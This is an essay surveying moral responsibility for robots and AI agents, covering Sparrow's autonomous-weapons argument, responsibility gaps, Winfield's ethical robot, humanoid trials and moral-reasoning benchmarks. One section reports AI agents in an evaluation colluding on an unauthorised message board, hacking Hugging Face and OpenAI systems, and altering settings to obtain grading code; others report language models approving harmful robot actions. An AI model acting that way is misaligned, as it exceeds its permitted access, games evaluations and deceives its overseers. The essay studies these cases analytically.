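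Praise also has more than one purpose. "Good dog" expresses affection and makes the behaviour more likely. Someone who praises a nurse for sitting up all night with a frightened patient credits her with seeing that he needed company and acting for that reason. The difference is clearer with blame. If a guide dog leads its owner in front of a car, people will ask about its training, and the trainer may correct or retire it, but few would think the dog owed anyone an explanation. People can therefore share praise with a trained non-human if praise means valuing and encouraging what it does, but it does not follow that they can share answerability with it.

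### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whom to put on trial if an autonomous weapon commits what would normally be a war crime. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken them for anyone else. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or wanted revenge for the robots they had destroyed. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

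1. It is wrong to fight a war with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom people can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for the decisions of a sufficiently autonomous weapon.
3. The officer who ordered its use is not responsible for them either.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.

It follows that it is wrong to use such weapons.

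Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives have a right to know who is responsible and why they died. He accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons that would regularly leave nobody responsible.

The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming them for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

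Someone who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target, and is responsible if it does. Sparrow thinks this reasoning doesn't extend to an officer who uses a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the weapon's actions without determining them.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow says that to hold someone responsible is to regard them as an appropriate target of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, send shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it. Sparrow argues that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling, so that if they later learned it was innocent, they would feel they had seriously wronged it. Machines that could suffer like this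 would be "moral persons", and their deaths in battle would matter as much as those of human soldiers, which would defeat the purpose of sending them.

Sparrow does not think the army can avoid the problem for long by having a human approve every attack. Battles are becoming too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the communication links. Even a pilot with the final say may rely on a computer to tell friend from foe.

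Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier acts independently enough that the commander does not control the child's actions, but the child does not understand enough to be responsible for them. Sparrow expects robots to remain between tools and moral agents for the foreseeable future.

The comparison can also be used against Sparrow. If a commander armed a child, few people would excuse him on the grounds that the child picked the victims. He knowingly gave lethal decisions to someone who could not answer for them, so it seems fair to blame him for the results even if he could not foresee any particular death. The same applies to an officer who launches a weapon knowing that it might massacre prisoners. If the officer had excellent reasons to trust the weapon, blaming him would be unfair, but the massacre would then look more like the accidents that Sparrow accepts.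 Sparrow would have to show that such cases would be typical.

Sparrow also claims that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is doubtful even for humans. A woman who hires a killer is responsible for the murder even though the killer is fully autonomous, and his guilt does not reduce hers.

The premise about punishment is also controversial. A murderer who dies during the crime is still to blame, although nobody can punish him. Sparrow can accept this, because he requires only that punishment be conceivable. A man left unable to suffer by an illness is a harder case. If he kills someone and understands exactly what he is doing, he is not obviously blameless, even though prison would not make him suffer. Sparrow's first premise also relies partly on the relatives' right to an explanation, and a machine might be able to explain its reasons even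 if it could not suffer.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described the general problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). A responsibility gap is a harm for which it is not appropriate to hold any human or machine responsible. Matthias argued that the makers of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its behaviour, and so are not responsible for it. In his view, society could either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap.

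Later philosophers divided the problem into four gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) sets out. In a culpability gap, nobody can legitimately blame any human for the harm. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved cannot explain to others why a decision came out as it did. In a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from public institutions. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm. An investigator could close some of these gaps but not others, for example by finding out exactly why the care robot stood still without finding anyone to blame.

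The law may have gaps too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, because the agent has no legal personhood and its developer could not have predicted what it would do.

Matthias concludes rather quickly that people are not to blame for machine behaviour they cannot predict. The owner of a guard dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but knows that it may bite someone. Similarly, a manufacturer may not know which mistakes a care robot will make, but it can still test the robot, limit what it does and warn buyers. If the manufacturer does none of this, its ignorance of the details is a poor excuse.

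A harder case is one in which everybody took proper care. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that even then there is no responsibility gap. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, which might be only that he did his best and could not stop in time.

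Kiener generalises this into a sufficient condition. People are answerable for a harm, even without fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. He imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, makes it speed up when fog briefly seems to clear. Its owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. The car crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused this. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for the whole crash, because each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it.

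By this standard, many people could be answerable for the old man's fall. They might include the engineers who wrote the fall detector, the team that tested it, the manager who bought the robot and the nurse who recorded that he disliked being touched. Kiener calls this "responsibility abundance" and thinks it creates a different problem, because it is impractical to make everyone answer and arbitrary to single out a few.

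Kiener's account handles answerability better than liability. He accepts that there may be nobody to blame, and challenges people who believe in the responsibility gap to explain why anyone would need blame if a fair system of answering were in place. Relatives of the surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example might say that the deaths were no ordinary accident, because something decided to kill the soldiers. Their complaint is strong if the aircraft is enough of an agent to do wrong. If it is not, nobody murdered the soldiers, and their deaths are more like the lorry driver's case than they seem.

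Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but worry less about them. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome them. This might be right if a robot had to choose which of two falling residents to catch, since any nurse who made that choice would feel terrible. The argument is less persuasive in the old man's case, because the robot could have caught him without harming anyone else.

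Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. A director who signed such an agreement would owe the family an explanation and perhaps compensation. But as Behdadi and Munthe point out, if blame depends on who deserves it, a volunteer cannot take it away from an agent who does.

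### Corporations

People hold corporations responsible even though corporations have no feelings of their own, so perhaps a machine does not need feelings to be responsible either. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) describes the philosopher Christian List's version of this argument. List holds that a responsible agent must be able to make normative judgements about its options and respond correctly to them, get the information it needs to do so, and control which option it takes. A company can make such judgements through a compliance department or an ethics committee. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet these conditions in some other way, although he denies that an unconscious system would have the full range of moral protections.

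Companies are a fairly good comparison for robots when it comes to making decisions. A committee can reach a judgement that none of its members would have reached alone, so a company's judgement is not simply that of any one person in it. But people still supply the company's moral understanding, and a robot would have to supply its own.

The comparison between robots and companies is weaker for sanctions. A fine affects a care company because its owners lose money, its directors fear for their jobs and some of its staff are ashamed, and these people can change what the company does. If a court fined a care robot, the care home would pay. Engineers could design the robot to avoid fines, but the fine would then be a training signal, and the victim's family might doubt that it punished anybody.

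Machines can also be copied, which complicates blame and punishment. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares AI systems with corporations and raises the question of whether people would hold all versions of a machine responsible for what one of them did. If two hundred care homes each used a robot with the same software, and one robot let someone fall, the manufacturer would be wise to correct them all. But if the correction were meant as a punishment, it would also punish the 199 robots that had done nothing wrong.

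### Gogoshin's case for responsible robots

Gogoshin starts from how people actually hold one another responsible, following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who explained responsibility through reactions such as resentment and gratitude. On this approach, a responsible agent is a fitting target of these reactions and belongs to the moral community.

In one of Gogoshin's examples, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment is unpleasant, which gives the man a reason to keep his promises in future. But the resentment did not make his conduct wrong, since breaking the promise would have been wrong without it. Gogoshin concludes that blame and praise directly shape only behaviour. People seldom ask why someone did the right thing, and wrongdoers' explanations are often rationalisations. On this view, blame and praise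 require only the capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms.

A robot with this capacity would therefore be responsible and belong to the moral community. Gogoshin does not claim that such a robot would be morally autonomous or have all the rights other members have. She leaves others to determine whether engineers can build one.

People cannot observe motives directly, but they often revise their blame when they learn more. If the friend discovers that the man missed the move because he was driving a neighbour to hospital, the resentment will probably fade, although the broken promise is the same. Blaming practices therefore seem to track reasons as well as behaviour, if imperfectly. Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible. Oddly, this implies that some of the worst offenders would not be responsible,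 while a well-behaved robot would be.

Gogoshin concedes that robots cannot feel guilty or be hurt by condemnation, so blaming them would leave a "blame vacuum" and could lead people to look for scapegoats. But an agent can be responsible even if actively blaming it is pointless. Victims also get no satisfaction from some humans, such as people struggling with addiction or mental disorder. For both these people and robots, Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", social institutions that take responsibility for those who cannot and give their victims some recourse.

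A care home could adopt this idea by appointing someone to meet families after a robot's failure and setting up a fund to compensate them. Engineers could also use people's negative reactions to retrain the robot, as Gogoshin suggests. These measures are sensible, but they would make an institution answer to the old man's family, which many opponents of robot responsibility want anyway.

### Deciding how far to include machines

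Behdadi and Munthe would decide how far to include a robot in practices of moral responsibility without first settling whether it is a moral agent. They would consider the value of its task, the harm it might do and the social effects of letting it share responsibility with people. Inclusion can be partial, as when a care home requires a robot to explain its decisions at incident reviews, as nurses do, but never lets it take the blame. Behdadi and Munthe think that Sullins's comparison with working dogs allows for giving a machine responsibilities that fit its training. For very advanced machines, they suggest children as a better comparison, because adults hold them responsible for more as they grow up.

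They acknowledge a "demarcation problem". A criterion strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some humans who ought to be included, and loosening it to include all those humans may admit some machines. Requiring remorse, for instance, might exclude psychopaths along with the robot.

Behdadi and Munthe also ask what would happen if social value were enough to justify holding someone responsible. A society might then have a reason to blame infants or people with severe intellectual disabilities whenever this was useful. Most people would find that unjust, which suggests that usefulness alone cannot make blame fitting. Their approach therefore works better for reporting and correction, which are meant to prevent harm, than for blame, which implies that someone deserves it.

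### Who benefits when people blame the machine

A care company might welcome the claim that its robot was responsible for a harm, because this would seem to settle who was to blame without any consequences for the company. *No One to Blame* (2026), an interview study, warns that when AI systems seem human, users may treat them as agents and shift accountability onto them. One participant, who researches AI regulation, complained that the "science fiction idea" of a conscious machine acting by itself does damage by distracting from the harm AI already causes. In The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

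Blaming a robot need not excuse anyone, since Kiener is right that several parties can each be fully responsible. But in practice, a company's lawyers would probably use the robot's guilt as a reason not to pursue anyone else. This is a good argument against any rule that lets a machine replace a human as the responsible party. It does not show that machines could never be responsible, because a claim that helps a guilty company can still be true.

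Several works from 2026 hold humans responsible, as Keshet does for language models. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". It argues that the ability to stop pursuing an objective for the sake of a norm is all-or-nothing, and that systems built on optimisation lack it. It concludes that these systems bear no responsibility and that using them concentrates responsibility on people.

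This conclusion does not follow from the machine's incapacity alone. Sparrow also denies that the machine is responsible, and for that reason concludes that nobody is. Closing this responsibility gap requires showing that particular people had duties and the means to carry them out. *Agency and Architectural Limits* does assign such duties, making designers responsible for choices of architecture, deployers for the settings in which they use a system, and operators for checking what it does.

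Without this detail, "humans are responsible" can easily come to mean whichever human was nearest. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that requiring a person to approve a machine's decisions may encourage rubber-stamping and move responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff. Public opinion may make this worse, since the experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that people shift responsibility onto the human member of a human-AI team. A night nurse nominally supervising twelve robots could be blamed for a fall on another floor, although the managers who assigned one nurse to twelve robots had much more power to prevent it.

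## What existing robots and AI agents can do

Swiderska and Küster wrote in 2020 that robots with autonomy, intentionality and responsibility towards others were still science fiction. In 2014, engineers in Bristol had built a small robot that left its route to keep another robot from falling into a hole. By autumn 2026, humanoid robots were making beds in homes they had never entered. AI agents, programs that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, had broken into another company's systems during a test. The 2020 claim has held up better for some of its three conditions than for others.

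### A robot that looked ten seconds ahead

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and his colleagues Blum and Liu describe a small wheeled robot that they called A, after Asimov. The robot had a "consequence engine", a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which it used to try out actions before taking them. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. Their small arena contained a virtual hole, a square 60 centimetres across. A could detect the hole but H could not, so H drove straight towards it.

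Every half second, the engine simulated about thirty moves that A could make, followed each one for ten seconds, and estimated the danger to A and to H. It could not simulate more because the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, which allowed only 300 simulated seconds in each half second. Winfield and colleagues explain the method with a simpler case, in which a robot and a human approach a hole and the robot has only four moves. They rate the danger of each move from zero (safe) to ten (fatal).

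| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The two collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

A robot built only to protect itself would turn left or stand still, so the researchers added a rule. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. In this case, the robot goes right and bumps into her, although this raises its own danger from zero to four. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, points out that the rule closely matches Asimov's first law, including the part about harm through inaction.

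In the first trial, A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, H headed for the hole, and A left its own route to drive into H's path. H's obstacle avoidance then made it turn aside, which kept it out of the hole in every run, and A went on to its destination.

The third trial added another stand-in for a human, H2, which was heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, A saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. It usually had time to save at least one, but in the failed runs it started towards one robot, turned when it detected the danger to the other, and lost so much time that both fell in. Its successes were partly luck, because the robots never started from exactly the same place at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes registered the danger to one of them first. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) notes that A itself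 never fell into the hole.

Winfield had deliberately not programmed a rule for choosing between the two, partly because he thought ethicists rather than engineers should choose the rule. A reader of his blog pointed out that Asimov had foreseen the problem in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot that finds two options equally bad picks one at random and sticks to it.

A could not stick to a choice because its controller kept no record of what it had been doing and chose again every half second. Functionalists about the mind say that an intention lasts until there is a reason to reconsider it, and nothing in A lasted in that way. The third trial therefore gives observers a reason to doubt that A meant to save H in the second, though someone who watched only the second would naturally say that it did. This suggests that observers should see a machine in several kinds of situation before they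 credit it with an intention.

A also relied on outside help. Its simulator ran on a laptop beside the arena, and a camera system tracked the robots for it. The researchers had programmed its model of the world in advance, so it could not have handled a moving hole. They did not suggest that an ethicist would call A ethical in any formal sense. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) later applied the idea to a humanoid robot. In four experiments, in which a second humanoid stood in for the human, an added "Ethical Layer" enabled the robot to prevent harm.

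Winfield told the electronics magazine Elektor that a machine programmed to behave ethically can still be ethical, but that people can choose whether to behave well, while his robots are "hard-wired". In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, he describes the robot's ethics as consequentialist, meaning that it judges actions by their results, because a simulator can estimate those results. He finds it much harder to see how anyone would build a robot with duties or virtues. Véliz would presumably call the danger score a proxy for a moral reason, since A responds to a ten only by preferring a lower number. On the behavioural reading, though, A already ran without an operator in 2014 and acted, at some risk to itself, to prevent harm to another. Swiderska and Küster's 2020 statement was therefore a little too strong for that reading even when they made it.

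### From camera image to movement

Engineers wrote A's rule by hand, but many newer humanoids run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and a plain-language instruction and produce movements. *HWAM* (2026) traces their history. In 2023, PaLM-E fed a robot's observations into a language model so that the model could plan. RT-2, from the same year, produced movements as tokens, the units in which language models produce text, so that it could use what it had learned from pictures and words to control a robot. Several later systems generate continuous movements instead. One of them, π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2026, can combine skills in new ways and transfer them between robots with different bodies.

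*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common robot design with three layers. If someone asks the robot to put a cup in the sink, a large vision-language model first uses the camera image to identify the cup and locate the sink. A faster model turns this into commands for reaching and grasping. A controller then coordinates the joints so that the robot carries out the movement without falling over.

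The layers run at different speeds. In *Helix*, from the Californian company Figure, the middle layer issues new movements 200 times a second, while the top layer deals more slowly with the goal. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version whose middle layer takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs commands for the whole body, down to individual fingers. Figure trained the lowest layer entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel virtual environments.

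This division matters for the care robot and the falling man. The slow layer would probably handle an old man's request that nobody touch him, because that requires understanding language and people. But a man who trips may hit the floor in about a second. If the fast layer caught him before the slow layer had evaluated the situation, the catch would be a trained reflex, like the safety devices that Moor calls implicit ethical agents. A nurse who grabs a falling patient without thinking still gets some credit, perhaps because she has made herself into a person who reacts that way. The robot has done nothing comparable, because its engineers trained its reflexes in simulation.

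Some robots also put their plans into words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) generates reasoning in ordinary language between movements. An observer can read, for example, that the robot is about to move a chair because somebody might trip over it. This makes it easier to attribute an intention to the robot, but the sentence is evidence of one only if it helped produce the movement.

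Huh and colleagues removed the middle layer and connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. They gave it a memory of where things were and a library of ready-made skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen it had never seen, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice, and fetched medicine its user had asked for that was out of view. If an action failed, the model received that information and could revise its next decision. The robot also kept track of what it had finished and what still needed doing, so it could keep working on a task in a way that Winfield's robot could not.

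The experiment also matters because the model controlling the robot was a general-purpose one that the researchers could replace with another. If they are right that such a model can direct a robot without further training, robots could benefit from improvements in AI reasoning soon after chatbots do.

### Chores that robots do unaided

In September 2026, Figure ran one of the more demanding tests of household robots. It rented thirty homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids running its Helix 2.5 model to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots had practised these chores elsewhere but had not trained in these homes, and the toys, towels and bedding were new to them.

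*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of their housework trials. Partly finished tasks earned no credit. A robot tidying a living room had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and one folding a towel also had to put it in the basket. An attempt also failed if a person had to step in for safety. A comparison model with the same design and practice data, but without earlier training on Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour, completed only 9 per cent of the trials.

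The comparison is well designed, because the two models differed in only one respect. It shows that some of what robots learn from human behaviour carries over to unfamiliar rooms. But a robot that fails more than four times in ten is not yet much use to a household, and *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure itself warns that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics. The tasks also involve objects rather than people. A badly folded towel harms nobody, so success at folding one is evidence of skill but little evidence of whether a robot would treat harm as a reason to act differently.

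Factories are easier for robots because the same parts arrive in the same way. In a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina in 2025, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 parts an hour. BMW added safety barriers and partitions.

Google DeepMind has concentrated on controlling the whole body. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that controls a humanoid from feet to fingertips and lets robots work in teams. According to *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026), the model could walk a humanoid across a room and tidy up, but its dexterity still lagged. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a companion model that interprets video, calls software tools and coordinates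 several robots. In November the company followed these with a version meant to improve dexterity, reliability and safety. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable yet, and *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (InfoQ, 2026) lists faster learning as another aim.

Humanoids are still rare compared with other robots. Five million industrial robots were at work in 2025. Makers shipped an estimated 16,500 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year before, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). Nearly all came from China, while Tesla, Figure and 1X were still increasing production. The same outlet's *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026) says that handling unfamiliar jobs reliably remains an unsolved problem.

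Care is even harder. Salvador cites a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots that supported older people. The review found benefits for depression and quality of life, but also concerns about usability and safety. The studies covered many kinds of robots, and their results do not show that the humanoids now on sale can safely lift, wash or steady anyone. The care robot that could have caught the old man is still partly imaginary in 2026, mainly because it has to be dependable around frail people.

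### When a person is steering

A robot that seems to act by itself may have a person supervising it remotely. The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. It is due to ship with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise chores that are new to it or too complicated. Its hands have touch sensors and can control how hard they grip, but Vargas (2026) concludes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

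People also steer robots to train them. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day making a humanoid pour the same cup of coffee. While he steers it, the robot is a telerobot in Sullins's sense, and any skill or care in the pouring is his. Later the robot may pour coffee alone. It would then be autonomous in the engineer's sense, even though it learned the movements from recordings of such sessions.

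Viewers often can't easily tell whether a robot in a video is acting autonomously or being steered by a person. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a small website about AI, checked ten popular videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, said that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partly labelled, five did not say, and the site could not check the last. None said when a person was steering. Ten videos are a small sample, and a missing label does not mean there was an operator. Still, a viewer who concludes from such a video that a robot meant to be gentle with a glass may be attributing a human operator's intentions to the robot.

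With NEO, responsibility can shift within a single chore. Suppose the robot is helping an elderly woman out of a chair, and she falls just as a remote expert takes over. If the expert moved the arm too quickly, he is responsible. If the robot moved the arm while he only watched, the family might ask whether he could have stopped it in time, and whether 1X should have offered such help at all. An accurate record of who controlled each movement would show which case applies and probably help answer the family's questions.

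### Robots and harmful instructions

A robot can do wrong by carrying out bad instructions perfectly. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked several language models whether a robot should carry out various harmful tasks. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious injury or other serious harm. Most approved taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. Several also accepted a robot brandishing a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers.

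*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) let language-model agents act in a simulated home. It gave them 750 household tasks, some safe and others hazardous, covering ten kinds of danger. When the instructions were detailed, the most cautious agent refused only 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks. The agents varied considerably in how well they completed tasks, but all of them were poor at recognising danger.

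Written rules seem to help language models choose actions that people find acceptable. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) takes its questions from moments in 824 works of science fiction when a robot or AI made an important decision. Human voters judged which answers were acceptable. The decisions in the stories matched the voters' judgements only 21.2 per cent of the time. A language model's answers matched them 79.4 per cent of the time without special instructions and 95.8 per cent with the best "constitution", a list of principles given to the model before it answers. The constitutions compared included Asimov's laws, the Hippocratic oath and lists written by a model. When prompts pushed the model towards bad behaviour, agreement fell to 23.3 per cent without a constitution, but a constitution raised it to 92.3 per cent.

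These results conflict less than they seem to. A story about a robot deciding whether to betray its crew makes the moral stakes obvious, whereas a model told to fetch a cane has to consider what the cane is for and who is leaning on it to recognize that anything moral is at stake. The models in the first two tests are also old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones probably refuse more often.

But a higher refusal rate would not necessarily mean better moral understanding. A robot that never touched a cane would pass a test that contained only malicious requests, but would be useless to a man who wanted his cane hung up. A better test would change one fact at a time, as the simulator test of the care robot did. The robot should take the cane if the cane's owner asks, leave it if a visitor asks as a joke, and take it from a man who is hitting someone with it. None of the three studies reports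 results from quite this kind of test on a physical robot.

### AI agents without bodies

Software has gone further than robots in working alone. The best AI agents now complete programming jobs that would occupy a skilled person for a day or longer, and developers set large numbers of them to work together. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that make something an agent to a greater or lesser degree:

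1. It represents its surroundings, its own state and what it could do.
2. It has goals and uses its resources to pursue them.
3. It forms expectations about how good the results of its options would be.
4. It selects and starts a course of action.
5. It plans sequences of actions and monitors its progress.
6. It learns when results differ from what it expected.
7. It does all this more or less without outside control.

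Current AI agents have most of these seven capacities to a considerable degree. Chai and Railton separately list self-reflection, an understanding of other minds, and the ability to regulate oneself in light of norms as marks of more sophisticated agency. An agent could therefore have all seven capacities to a high degree without ever considering whether it ought to do what it is doing.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal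 the answers. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents built on the work of other agents to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

Attributing intentions to an agent meets Sullins's condition only if no simpler explanation works. METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, and still explained the attack by what the agents were trying to find out. This is about as strong as evidence for apparent intention gets. It is less clear that the agents intended harm. A student who breaks into a teacher's office to read the marking scheme may wish the teacher no harm, but most people would still say the student intentionally did something wrong.

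The incident is also a good test of autonomy. The people who ran the evaluation set the task, and OpenAI's training presumably gave the agents whatever disposition they had to seek high scores, but breaking into another company was the agents' own idea. On the behavioural reading, that shows plenty of autonomy. Hakli and Mäkelä would say the agents were still pursuing an aim that engineers had built into them, and could point out that nothing in the episode suggests the agents abandoned it.

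About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack, but the number alone doesn't show why. Some may never have come across the plan or may have been busy with something else, in which case their absence has no moral significance. If others considered joining and declined because the systems belonged to someone else, they showed some of the responsiveness to moral reasons that Semler requires.

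On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). That the state sued the company rather than the agents proves little about whether the agents were to blame, since no court could have tried them. But California's allegation that the attack was foreseeable challenges Matthias's claim that makers cannot predict what their learning machines will do. If a court agrees with California, this harm will not fall into a responsibility gap, however independently the agents acted.

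### Moral reasoning on paper

Language models often do well when researchers question them about ethics. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues compared six leading models with non-experts and professional philosophers. All had to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to moral reasons, reach a judgement and recognise when they needed more information. In the first experiment, which used the short ethical scenarios common in this research, the models generally did better than the non-experts. When the second experiment buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

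The reversal matters because real situations are more like the second experiment. A care robot receives images of a corridor with a tea trolley, a radio and six residents, one of whom is leaning a little too far forward, rather than a paragraph stating that an old man has tripped and is about to break his hip. Semler counts noticing such features as the first part of responding to moral reasons, so a robot that missed them would fail at that point, however well it could discuss the case afterwards.

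Most tests do not measure whether a model can pick out what is morally relevant in a situation. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. Of these, 66 relied on fixed cases, which may have appeared in a newer model's training data, and 37 used artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems. Nearly all the papers supplied cases with the morally relevant features already picked out. The survey found only one that gave models a raw stream of information and left them to identify those features. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging. Only five used anything other than text, so the research is a poor guide to how machines that can see would perform.

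Snoswell and colleagues also report that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. A model may correctly explain why an act is wrong and then perform it when acting as an agent. Keshet would treat this as a sign that the model is not committed to anything it states. People fail in the same way, and we usually call them weak or hypocritical without denying that they understand. Researchers could test a model's commitment by pointing out the inconsistency and watching what it does over the following weeks.

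Snoswell and colleagues suggest that if a model can recognise good conduct better than it can produce it, developers could use its judgements to train its behaviour. That would make the machine a more reliable agent on the behavioural reading, but it would not persuade those who doubt that the model's judgements mean anything to it.

### How much is still science fiction

The table applies the conditions to humanoid robots and AI agents as of December 2026. It lists moral understanding separately, though Swiderska and Küster do not, because many philosophers think nobody can be responsible without it. Responsibility here means Sullins's role responsibility on the behavioural reading and being a fitting target of blame on the demanding reading.

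| Condition | Reading | Humanoid robots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Behavioural | Met for short chores, and lost whenever an operator takes over | Met, including for long tasks |
| | Demanding | Not shown: people choose the final goals | Not shown: agents devise their own means, but people and training supply most final goals |
| Intention | Behavioural | Partly met: robots pursue plans, but few that are good or bad towards anyone | Met: METR explained the July attack by the agents' motives |
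| | Demanding | Disputed between functionalists and critics such as Johnson | Disputed between functionalists and critics such as Keshet |
| Moral understanding | Behavioural | Little evidence, most of it from text or simulation | Partly met: strong on prepared cases, weaker when the relevant facts are buried |
| | Demanding | Not shown, and impossible without feeling if Véliz is right | Not shown, and impossible without feeling if Véliz is right |
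| Responsibility | Behavioural | Barely met: robots have jobs, but a schedule or a program explains most of what they do | Partly met: agents fill working roles but may break the rules that go with them |
| | Demanding | Not shown: their makers, owners and operators answer for them | Not shown: California sued OpenAI |

Swiderska and Küster's statement about robots is still largely true on the behavioural reading. The relevant abilities exist in separate systems: Figure's humanoids can work in a stranger's bedroom, Winfield's robot acted to prevent harm, and language models can explain why harm is wrong. Nobody has yet shown one robot doing all of this dependably around people. On the same reading, autonomy and intention in AI agents are no longer "science fiction".

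The gap between today's humanoids and the care robot is mostly one of engineering. A care robot would have to succeed far more often than 56 per cent of the time, handle people safely, notice a stumble in a crowded corridor and act on the principles it can state. These problems are hard, but everyone could agree when a better robot had solved them. A change in training data raised the success rate from 9 to 56 per cent, and the *HomeBody* experiment suggests that engineers can already put a strong general model in charge of a body. The claim that no such care robot exists may therefore need checking every year.

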